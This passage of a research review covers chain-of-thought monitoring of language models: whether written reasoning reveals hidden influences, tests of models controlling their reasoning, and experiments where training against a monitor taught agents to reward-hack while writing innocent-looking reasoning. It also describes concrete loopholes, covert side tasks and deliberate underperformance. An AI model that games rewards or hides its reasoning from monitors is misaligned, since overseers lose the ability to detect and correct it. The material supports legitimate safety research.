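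Nobody knows how the attribute influenced the model without this showing in the text. It may have shifted many small judgements. The model may also have used it without comment, as a doctor might when applying the normal range of a laboratory value for women. Or the model may have reasoned about the attribute internally without writing this down. Only the last possibility resembles an agent withholding its thoughts, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three.

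Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m once m is large enough, except when a model was trained directly to make its reasoning look good, has strong control over what it writes, or reasons illegibly. They did not test this hypothesis. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely reached Level 3.m when they found nearly perfect monitorability, but can't be sure without detailed measurements.

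The results come from harmless tasks, so it is hard to say how much they matter for sabotage. A patient's sex is a single fact that can nudge a decision, whereas some sabotage requires a plan with many steps. The experiment more closely resembles an agent's preference biasing its research or its choice between two designs. The score also treats an attribute with a sizeable effect as important enough to mention, although it might only have tipped close decisions. And because the score doesn't penalise false mentions, a model that named every attribute as an influence would score perfectly.

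### Larger models follow their written steps

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning leaves out an important influence. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) measured this dependence separately from such omissions, using a task in which every correct intermediate step is known.

The model starts with the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and receives a list of 2 to 24 swaps. It writes down the contents of all the boxes after each swap. Xin replaced one of these lines with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. If the model relies on its written steps, it should give the answer that follows from the false arrangement, but if it has tracked the boxes internally, it could return to the true one.

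Xin tested 25 open models. The table shows some of those that were trained further after their initial training on text. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 24, or 4.2%.

| Model | Followed the false step | Followed it, where the model's own earlier steps were right | Correct without written steps, 2 swaps | Correct without written steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
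| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 49% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98% | 98% | 43% | 5% |

The larger models followed the false step far more often. This is partly because they track the boxes better, and a model that can't track the boxes can't carry a false arrangement forward correctly either. Across all 25 models, following the false step correlated at 0.99 with getting the original steps right. But larger models still followed the false step more often when Xin counted only problems in which the model's own earlier steps had been correct. The models hardly ever returned to the true arrangement.

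Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning. Xin argues that the effect of size depends on whether the task exceeds what the model can do internally. When a model can solve a problem internally, the written steps may be redundant. No model that Xin tested could manage four swaps without writing, so the written steps were necessary for that task. The last two columns of the table also show that the limit on what models can do internally is starting to rise, since larger models increasingly solved two swaps without writing.

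This supports the claim that when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, it does the computation in that reasoning, at least for one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is compatible with the diagnosis results, because Xin measured whether the answer depends on the text, while Bürger and colleagues measured whether the text discloses an influence. The box task has no hidden preference or side task to disclose. In a diagnosis, a model could follow all of its written reasoning even though the patient's sex affected what it wrote.

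### Correct answers with invalid working

Reasoning can also help a model even when its steps are not a correct way to reach the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using synthetic word problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

They trained small models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, showing them only valid working. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the models' correct answers came with invalid working. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid working at 23 operations had correct arithmetic and no undefined terms. The mistake in these cases, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, showed up only when the program compared the working with the problem.

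Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on working in which they had shuffled together all the words and symbols from the first 10% or 30% of the sentences and left the rest intact. The models learned to write scrambled openings of their own, so none of their working was valid. The table shows how often they still got the answer right.

| What the model learned to write | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
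|---|---|---|---|
| Valid working | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No working | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Scrambling the first 10% of the sentences in a model's reasoning barely reduced its performance. With 30% scrambled, it did much worse, but still far better than a model that wrote no reasoning. So text can carry useful computation even when a reader cannot follow part of it.

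These models are tiny, and the researchers taught them to write scrambled text, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what large models normally do. The models trained on valid working are more relevant to monitoring, because their working became less reliable on unfamiliar problems even without any incentive for concealment. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, much more capable models also reached some right answers through faulty reasoning.

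Invalid reasoning steps are a bigger problem for a monitor that has to infer what the agent did from those steps than for one that looks for a stated intention to cheat, since a flawed derivation can still contain such a statement. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so an invalid step does not show what the model computed internally.

### More computation without writing

The necessity argument weakens if a model can do more before it has to write. A change in architecture can allow this. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report *opaque serial depth*, a measure from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest series of dependent steps a model can perform without expressing any of them in readable form.

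A transformer with 100 layers can pass information through at most 100 layers in sequence before it writes the next token, however much text it reads. If it runs through its layers four times for each token, the limit rises to 400. If it can pass its final internal state directly to the next forward pass, without turning it into a token, the limit grows with the number of passes. A thousand passes through the original 100 layers would allow computation through 100,000 layers in sequence, without necessarily leaving a readable trace.

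A deeper model does not necessarily use its extra depth for hidden reasoning, so Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also suggests measuring whether a new design raises a model's ability without a chain of thought by more than its overall improvement would predict. It wants outside evaluators to verify the results for internal prototypes as well as released models. It recommends reporting whether agents can exchange internal states, because a monitor would have nothing to read if agents didn't communicate in words.

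Models can also become better at solving problems in a single pass without any change in architecture. A stronger model might then be able to decide immediately on a cheat that a weaker model has to plan at length. The cheat would drop from Level 3.m to Level 1, or to Level 0 if the stronger model could also do the rest of the task without reasoning.

Recent models have become much better at solving problems without reasoning first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had models answer competition maths problems without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed half the time on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra reached that failure rate only on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, although the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

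In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) lists this ability among the reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki adds that the company never expected the method to expose misaligned tendencies that don't use the chain of thought. It was meant to monitor the extra capability that models gain from reasoning, which becomes a smaller part of what a model can do as its ability without reasoning grows.

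### Less evidence in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's even in tests that did not encourage Astra to evade monitoring. Most of the tests came from the suite by Guan and colleagues, and Sol was the monitor. OpenAI compared the two models at similar lengths of reasoning. Astra scored lower at most lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. It also generally scored lower when the monitor saw the full transcript, but higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

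Most of the decline in the chain-of-thought scores came from short reasoning. Astra wrote less than Sol, more often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed, and more often wrote almost nothing. In three of the tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when both reasoned at length. In one of these, which used coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code when its reasoning was short, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI does not take Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

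Longer reasoning did not close the gap in two other tests. One used health questions in which the patient had stated an opinion, and the other concerned destructive actions. In both, the experimenters' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justifications Astra produced in its reasoning appeared unrelated to the change. Bürger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much smaller model, so it doesn't depend on Astra's new abilities. OpenAI did not establish whether Astra needed its reasoning to reach these answers, so the justifications may be rationalisations.

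Astra's higher scores when monitors saw only actions are only partly good news. Its final answers acknowledged some influences more often than Sol's. But in one sabotage test Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding its actions, and some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions.

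Another experiment comes close to testing the hypothesis about Level 3.m. OpenAI gave Astra programming work and a secret maths problem, chosen so that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve it. Astra could solve such problems alongside the programming, but a monitor with the full transcript detected the maths every time. The monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which is easier than looking for unspecified sabotage. Even so, the result suggests that Astra could not hide a long calculation that it needed to write down.

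OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that does not require a chain of thought. A model may still evade the monitor on a task that requires a chain of thought if the incriminating part does not. In cases like the insecure package, the monitor has to rely on the model's actions. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be conspicuous enough to detect this way, but deliberate underperformance can look exactly like an honest failure.

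## What changes when the agent knows it is being monitored?

An agent that knows it is being monitored can give up the side task, choose less conspicuous actions, or try to keep the side task out of its reasoning. Keeping it out of the reasoning takes an unusual skill, because the agent has to control what it writes while still working out what to do. Until recently, reasoning models were very bad at this.

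### Five states of knowledge

An experimenter can control what the agent knows about the monitoring through the prompt or training. The table uses the example of the package with a known security hole.

| Condition | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing about a monitor | The prompt contains only the coursework and the side task |
| Told that a monitor exists | Something checks the run | METR's agents had to finish the side task without alerting an observer |
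| Told what it reads | The monitor's view | The prompt explains that the monitor sees commands but not reasoning |
| Told how it judges | What the monitor looks for | The prompt explains that the monitor checks packages against a list of unsafe versions |
| Able to learn from its verdicts | Which runs raised an alarm | Training rewards the agent for runs that the monitor does not flag |

The conditions mostly build on one another, but an agent that learns from the monitor's verdicts may discover how to avoid alarms without seeing a description of the monitor.

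An agent described as "unaware" has not been told about the monitor, but it may still suspect that there is one. Papers about monitoring are public, so a model trained on text from the web may have learned from them that developers read its reasoning. A model may also recognise a test without being told. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to extracts from its system card in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If the "unaware" agents already suspect that they are being monitored, telling other agents about the monitor makes less difference, and the experiment underestimates the effect of knowing.

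Knowing about the monitor can also change how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose an unaware agent misbehaves in 40 of 200 runs and the monitor flags 32 of them. When the agent is told about the monitor, it misbehaves in 10 of 200 runs and the monitor flags 5. The catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, but the number of missed bad runs also falls, from 8 to 5. The agent may have given up the obvious misbehaviour and kept the subtle kind. An experimenter can hold the frequency constant by instructing the agent to misbehave in every run, but then the test can't measure deterrence.

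The experimenter also needs innocent runs under each condition. An agent that knows a monitor is reading its reasoning may write differently even when it is doing nothing wrong, so a threshold that gave 5% false positives when the agent didn't know may give a different rate when it does.

### Knowing is not enough

To keep a plan out of its reasoning, an agent needs to know that the monitor reads the reasoning, have a motive for hiding the plan, and be able to control what it writes. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (March 2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measured this control separately. They worked with OpenAI to build a test suite called CoT-Control, which gives the model a simple instruction in place of a motive.

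The suite has 14,076 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a repair to real software, with one instruction about how to write the reasoning. Some instructions forbid certain words. For example, a model may have to reason about genetics without writing "chromosome". Others require the model to add something, such as a given word at the end of every sentence, or to use a certain style, such as lowercase letters only. The *controllability score* is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

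Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models: five from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3 and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5), and five open-weight models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek families. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the models OpenAI counted as current. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much more control and scored above that range.

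The same models were far better at controlling their final output than their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 61.9% of such instructions when they applied to its output and 2.7% when they applied to its reasoning, so the instructions were not too difficult. The models also understood them, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it.

### Size, length and being told

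Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning in the two open-weight families that Chen and colleagues compared, though the advantage tapered off at larger sizes. Longer reasoning and harder problems reduced control. Models had the least control when they needed the reasoning to get the answer right. This fits the necessity argument, because a model using its text as working memory can't freely rewrite it.

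Part of the effect of length may come from the scoring, which fails a chain of thought if the model slips even once. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of slipping in every 100 tokens. It will get through 1,000 tokens without a slip 60% of the time, but through 5,000 tokens only 8% of the time, even though its level of control is the same. Such strict scoring makes sense for concealment, since one revealing sentence may be enough to alert a monitor, but a fair comparison of two models then has to match the length of their reasoning.

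Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, greatly reduced control. Chen and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model trained this way on maths, and its control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Control also fell after reasoning training in four model families.

The researchers then told some models that their chain of thought was being monitored and others that they were being evaluated on how well they controlled it. These messages raised controllability by up to 4 percentage points. A rise of that size would take a model from 2.7% compliance to 6.7%, so it would still fail over 93% of the time. The rise is hard to interpret as evasion, because a monitor gives a model no obvious reason to write in lowercase. Mentioning the monitor may have made the models attend more closely to their reasoning.

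An automated search for prompts that increase control was only slightly more successful. The prompts it found worked on the instructions used in the search but worked poorly on new kinds of instructions, such as a ban on spaces between words.

OpenAI concluded at the time that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring, and began reporting it for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Scores were low at first but later rose. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed 1.7% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra followed 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

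### Control from 240 examples

A prompt can only bring out control that a model already has, but further training might add more. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested how much training this takes, using two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models. He let each model reason normally about a problem, edited the reasoning to follow an instruction, and trained the model on the edited version with the instruction added to the prompt. Some edits were trivial, such as deleting every comma. For others, GPT-4.1 shortened or translated the reasoning.

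Training on 240 examples raised the models' average score on 900 CoT-Control tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training instructions came from a different test suite, ReasonIF, so most of the CoT-Control instructions were new to the models. One instruction, to write in capitals, was very similar in both suites, but leaving it out only reduced the gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. The models improved most at avoiding certain words, inserting given sentences and keeping to upper or lower case.

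Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the models already had some of the ability and that the training brought it out. That seems plausible, since 240 examples are very few for teaching a new skill. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B had reasoned in lowercase except for a single capital letter. In another task, it had put a required sentence at the start of its reasoning but did not repeat it at the end. Small improvements in persistence would turn such near misses into successes.

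A score of 8.8% is still low, and Nishimura-Gasparian did not test whether the training made the models harder to monitor. Following an instruction can also disrupt a model's reasoning. When told to put the word "meow" between all the other words, the trained GPT-OSS-120B did so, but its text no longer contained any coherent reasoning. Hiding a plan this way would not help an agent with a task that it needs to reason about.

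Developers are unlikely to train models on such examples deliberately, but models' control over their reasoning can increase without that. It rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's policy is not to directly train the reasoning of its frontier models to look a certain way. Chen and colleagues pass on one possible explanation for the rise in GPT-5.1. That model learned to adapt the length of its thinking to the problem, which may have helped it control other aspects of its reasoning.

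### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined four factors that might affect how easy a model is to monitor: pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data generated by other models. The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

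The researchers measured two proxies for monitorability. *No-CoT capability*, which is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, relates to what Korbak and colleagues called necessity. *CoT controllability*, the ability that CoT-Control tests, relates to propensity, since a model with more control over its writing can more easily suppress a tendency to think aloud.

| Influence | Effect that OpenAI reports |
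|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability is particularly troublesome because reducing perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. Developers can hardly stop making their models better at predicting text, whereas they can choose not to adopt an architecture that hides more of the computation.

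The study calls both proxies imperfect but warns that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale towards more intelligent systems. Separate tests found that models with more control over their reasoning were not more successful at evading monitors. Higher controllability is therefore a sign of risk, but it does not show that a model can evade a monitor or has tried to.

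Astra has more control than Sol and is less monitorable. But it is also better at solving problems without reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in monitorability comes from control.

Developers can partly control how much reasoning a model writes. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI previously found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more capable model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, and the extra cost and delay add up for a company that handles millions of requests.

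### Why reinforcement learning can push control either way

The lifecycle study's finding is compatible with that of CoT-Control, in which reinforcement learning sharply reduced control. The lifecycle study found only that reinforcement learning *can* increase control, and "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training.

OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math was rewarded for correct answers to maths problems. Such training doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its style, so that ability may weaken. Fu, Li and colleagues found a similar effect in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning often followed a user's instructions less well while solving maths problems, especially when they wrote more.

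Commercial models go through reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks. If some of those tasks reward a model for following instructions in its output, the habit could spread to its reasoning. CoT-Control depends on a related assumption by Chen and colleagues that a model's ability to follow instructions will carry over from output to reasoning in roughly the same way as an ability to hide its aims would.

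Training data affects monitorability as well as control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examined earlier reports that models become more monitorable early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It found that the improvement did not occur in every case and depended strongly on the data, including its diversity.

The length of the reasoning may explain another part of the difference. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason for longer, which gives them more chances to slip. The fall in OLMo's score could therefore reflect both a real loss of control and longer reasoning. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with earlier models holds length roughly constant, so length can't be the main reason their scores differ. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in other ways.

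### Learning about a monitor from documents

Haskins and colleagues (2026), whom Puduppully and colleagues cite, found that models trained on documents describing a monitor can leave mention of misbehaviour out of their reasoning. Such descriptions could enter a model's training data by accident, so a model could learn to do this even if the developer never rewarded it for avoiding an alarm.

There is some evidence that developers can repair such damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including training on synthetic documents. They rewarded each model for reasoning that was informative about the model's output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour, and monitorability improved in all three. However, the method does not make a model forget what it has learned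 about monitors, and a more informative chain of thought could still omit a fact that the monitor needs.

### From avoiding a word to hiding a plan

A low controllability score is reassuring if hiding a plan is harder than avoiding a word. Chen and colleagues argued that it should be, in reply to a reader who suggested that a model might learn to steer its reasoning towards plausible excuses. They expected this to take more effort than writing in capitals, and noted that models also succeeded less often on the harder instructions in their suite.

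A model could score low on a test of arbitrary rules, such as avoiding a certain word, and still be good at making excuses. To avoid a word, a model has to remember the rule throughout its reasoning and write in a way that goes against its habits. An excuse can be natural text. An agent that calls an unsafe package "the compatible version" has no unusual rule to follow, and it may need to write only one misleading sentence. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat at maths wrote convincing justifications without any instruction to conceal what they were doing.

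An agent can keep a plan out of its written reasoning without controlling how that reasoning is worded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect a model that does a side calculation without writing it down. An agent may also write less. According to Financial Express, Astra sometimes wrote far fewer reasoning tokens when OpenAI told it that its chain of thought was being monitored, and some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

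Another reader thought a covert side task would be a closer proxy, and pointed to SHADE-Arena, which tests whether models can complete one without alerting a monitor. The success rate had risen from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues agreed that such a test would be useful, but they had chosen instructions because current models have little motive to pursue harmful side tasks and, even when given one, may fail because they are unreliable or honestly report what they are doing. A low success rate could therefore reflect a lack of motive, whereas CoT-Control uses direct instructions to elicit the behaviour.

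A model that fails to control its reasoning when asked might still do so for reasons of its own, as Nishimura-Gasparian points out. It could even fail on purpose, a possibility that a reader raised because the newer Claude models had lower scores than the older ones. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely, citing Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could covertly underperform in research tasks only when it had hidden reasoning that nobody monitored. They suspected instead that the newer models had been through more reinforcement learning, and that the training of earlier ones might have put pressure on their reasoning, but they had not tested either explanation.

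A low score still makes it less likely that a particular model can carefully edit a long chain of thought that it needs for its task, at least with the kinds of prompts tested. It is much weaker evidence about short reasoning or a single misleading sentence, and it doesn't limit what the next round of training could produce. That is why OpenAI describes the test as an early warning. A sharp rise in the score, like the one in Astra, gives a developer reason to test for evasion directly before relying on the model's reasoning.

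### What specialists expect

For *Loss of Oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They identified more than twenty ways the oversight of AI systems could get worse, and concluded that oversight will probably get worse unless developers intervene.

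The experts judged the chain of thought to be the most informative evidence for monitors, but under considerable pressure. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Reading a model's internal activity is promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Many of the experts thought that training models to be more honest and forthcoming could become central to oversight as models need to write out less of their reasoning, although most of this work is at an early stage.

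The experts disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use, since a model might behave honestly only because it recognises that it is in training. They also disagreed about the value of honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave). A model that misbehaves in one may have taken the situation as real, or it may have been playing along with what looked like a test. Both disputes depend on whether the model can tell training or a test from real use, which an experimenter can influence but not fully control.

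Interviews with 25 specialists are better suited to identifying risks than to measuring them. The report's severity and likelihood ratings are judgements, and they cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds evidence from the institute's own pre-release tests, which indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

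## Does training against a monitor teach a model to hide its misbehaviour?

Training against a monitor rewards an agent for reasoning that the monitor accepts. The agent can earn the same reward by behaving well or by continuing to misbehave while writing reasoning that looks innocent.

### Two ways to earn a clean verdict

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its code passes the visible tests. It earns another point when a monitor finds nothing wrong with its reasoning, and loses a point when the monitor flags it. These values come from an experiment by Anwar and colleagues, but the pass rates and flag rates below are invented.

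| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Flagged | Task reward | Monitor reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on an easy problem | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Honest work on a harder problem | 60% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that admits it | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cheating, with innocent-looking reasoning | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

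The monitor makes open cheating the worst option. Disguised cheating still beats honest work on the harder problem. If cheating always passes the tests, the disguised kind earns more than honest work when

1 − p > 2(m − f),

where p is the honest pass rate, m is the share of disguised cheating that the monitor flags, and f is its false positive rate. With the rates in the table, disguised cheating wins whenever honest work passes less than 90% of the time. If the monitor flagged 40% of disguised cheating instead of 10%, honest work would have to pass less than 30% of the time. A better monitor therefore helps, but it helps least on the problems that the agent can rarely solve.

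An agent can learn to hide its misbehaviour without planning to. In the training method that Anwar and colleagues used, the agent makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. An attempt that cheats but happens to include harmless-sounding reasoning scores higher than one that cheats in the same way and admits it. After many rounds, the agent still cheats but no longer admits it. Later papers report that Bowen Baker and colleagues observed this effect in 2025.

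### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues trained agents on three tasks, each with a flaw in the reward that an agent could exploit.

| Environment | Assigned work | What earns the task reward | How an agent can cheat | What counts as real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Passing two tests that the agent can see | Write code that works only for those two tests | Passing a third, hidden test as well |
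| BigMath | Hard maths problems | A correct answer or any negative number | Give a negative number | A correct answer |
| Lean4 | Translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean | A translation that compiles | Submit a trivial statement that compiles | A translation that compiles and that a judge model considers faithful |

A run counts as hacking if it earns the task reward without actually completing the task. This label is based on the output, so it does not depend on the agent's written reasoning. It is least certain in Lean4, where no program can check whether a translation is faithful and the judge model may make mistakes.

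The agents and the monitor were 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The monitor read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. To make cheating easy for the agents to discover, the researchers first trained the MBPP agent on examples of code that cheated, and they told the BigMath agent in its prompt that negative answers earned higher rewards. The experiments therefore show what happens to an agent's reasoning when it finds a loophole, but not how often an ordinary agent would find one.

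### Task reward alone and with monitor pressure

The main comparison is between agents trained on the task reward alone and agents trained on the task reward plus the monitor's verdict. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

| Environment | Training reward | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 95.7% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 1–40% |
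| BigMath | Task | 99.1% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3–7% |
| Lean4 | Task | 85.1% | 16.0% | 1–19% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0–1% |

Anwar and colleagues report plain accuracy, which depends on the hacking rate, so the last column works out the catch rate instead. If h is the hacking rate, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

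accuracy = hc + (1 − h)(1 − f).

The paper's tables don't give f, but it must lie between 0 and 1, and this confines c to the range shown.

In BigMath and Lean4, the monitor missed most of the hacking even when training did not reward the agent for being judged clean. The agents wrote what looked like a real attempt at the problem, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the loophole. Monitor pressure made detection worse in all three environments. In Lean4, detection was already so poor that it had little room to fall, and much of the drop in accuracy reflects the rise in hacking. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 14.9% accurate in the first Lean4 row and 1.6% accurate in the second.

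MBPP is the clearest case of damage from training against a monitor. The agent hacked less during roughly the first 400 of its 1,500 training steps. It then began to produce reasoning that misled the monitor, and the hacking returned.

The high catch rate in MBPP under task reward alone may partly reflect the monitor's instructions, which were to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking. The monitor could therefore flag an agent that had written almost nothing. Anwar and colleagues had another model rate how fully each chain of thought explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. The agent trained on task reward alone scored only 0.8 in MBPP. Monitor pressure raised this score to 1.7, and raised the BigMath score from 2.1 to 3.3, even though the monitor was catching less. Readability stayed close to the maximum of 4 throughout. A developer who checked only whether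 the reasoning was readable and thorough would have thought that monitor pressure had improved it.

### Why the control arm matters

In BigMath, the monitor caught about 32% of the hacking by agents that Anwar and colleagues trained on task reward alone, and at most 7% of the hacking by agents trained under monitor pressure. Without the first group for comparison, they could easily have blamed the monitor reward for all of the cases missed in the second. Monitor pressure can account for the drop from about 32% to 7% or less, but something else must account for the rest of the missed cases. In Lean4, that other cause accounted for nearly all of the missed hacking.

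The control arm has to match the monitored arm in everything except the monitor reward. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models that both learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment. They trained one with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. That model's reasoning did not match its output, while the other model's did. If only the monitored arm had a KL penalty, the experimenter might attribute an effect of the penalty to the monitor.

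*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the effect of the task reward also depends on the training data. A control arm from one environment therefore can't replace a missing one in another.

### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent the damage with a third reward, based on the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. It asks how much more likely an output is after the agent's own reasoning than after the reasoning from the agent's other attempts at the same problem. For attempt i, with prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the estimate is

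Î = log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/16) Σ P(o_i | x, z_k) ].

The sum covers the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The probabilities come from the agent, so the calculation doesn't need a monitor or labels showing which attempts were hacks.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.40 after its own chain of thought and 0.02 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.044, and Î is log(0.40 / 0.044), or about 2.2. If the output had a probability of 0.40 after all 16, Î would be 0. An agent that writes a generic attempt at a maths problem and then gives a negative number gets little of this reward, because the same number is about as likely after any other generic attempt. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap it, so that this reward doesn't outweigh the others.

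They compared this with a reward that uses the true labels, adding 1 point if the monitor's verdict is correct and subtracting 1 if it is wrong. With the MBPP values, any successful hack then earns a total of 1 point. If the monitor catches the hack, the agent gains a point for the correct verdict but loses one for being flagged. If the monitor misses it, the agent loses a point for the wrong verdict but gains one for not being flagged. An honest attempt that fails the tests but gets a clean verdict earns 2 points, more than a successful hack, so this reward discourages hacking directly as well as making it easier to detect.

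The next table shows the results of adding each of these rewards to the task and monitor rewards. The last column gives the score of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

| Environment | Added reward | Hacking rate | Real success | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| MBPP | True labels | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
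| BigMath | Mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| BigMath | True labels | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Lean4 | Mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Lean4 | True labels | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% | 93.7% |

The mutual-information reward greatly reduced hacking. Under the task and monitor rewards alone, agents hacked in 72% to 98% of runs, and real success was 25% in MBPP and about 1% in the other two environments. A developer with reliable labels could simply reward real success, and agents trained that way hacked in 3% to 7% of runs. The mutual-information reward achieved most of what the true labels achieved in MBPP and BigMath, and less in Lean4, which is impressive for a method that needs no labels.

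The evidence that the monitor got better at catching hacks is weaker. Anwar and colleagues stress that monitor accuracy stayed high, but when an agent rarely hacks, a monitor can be accurate by approving nearly everything. In Lean4 the monitor was much less accurate than if it had approved nearly everything. Missed hacks can't explain all of its errors, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 31% of the innocent runs. The ratings of how fully the reasoning explained the output are better evidence. Compared with monitor pressure alone, the new reward raised them from 1.7 to 2.6 in MBPP and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean4, with little change in BigMath.

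The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the Lean4 experiment with Google's Gemma 4 12B. Hacking reached 83% under task reward alone and 98% under monitor pressure, but fell to 18% with the mutual-information reward.

### What the mutual-information reward does not guarantee

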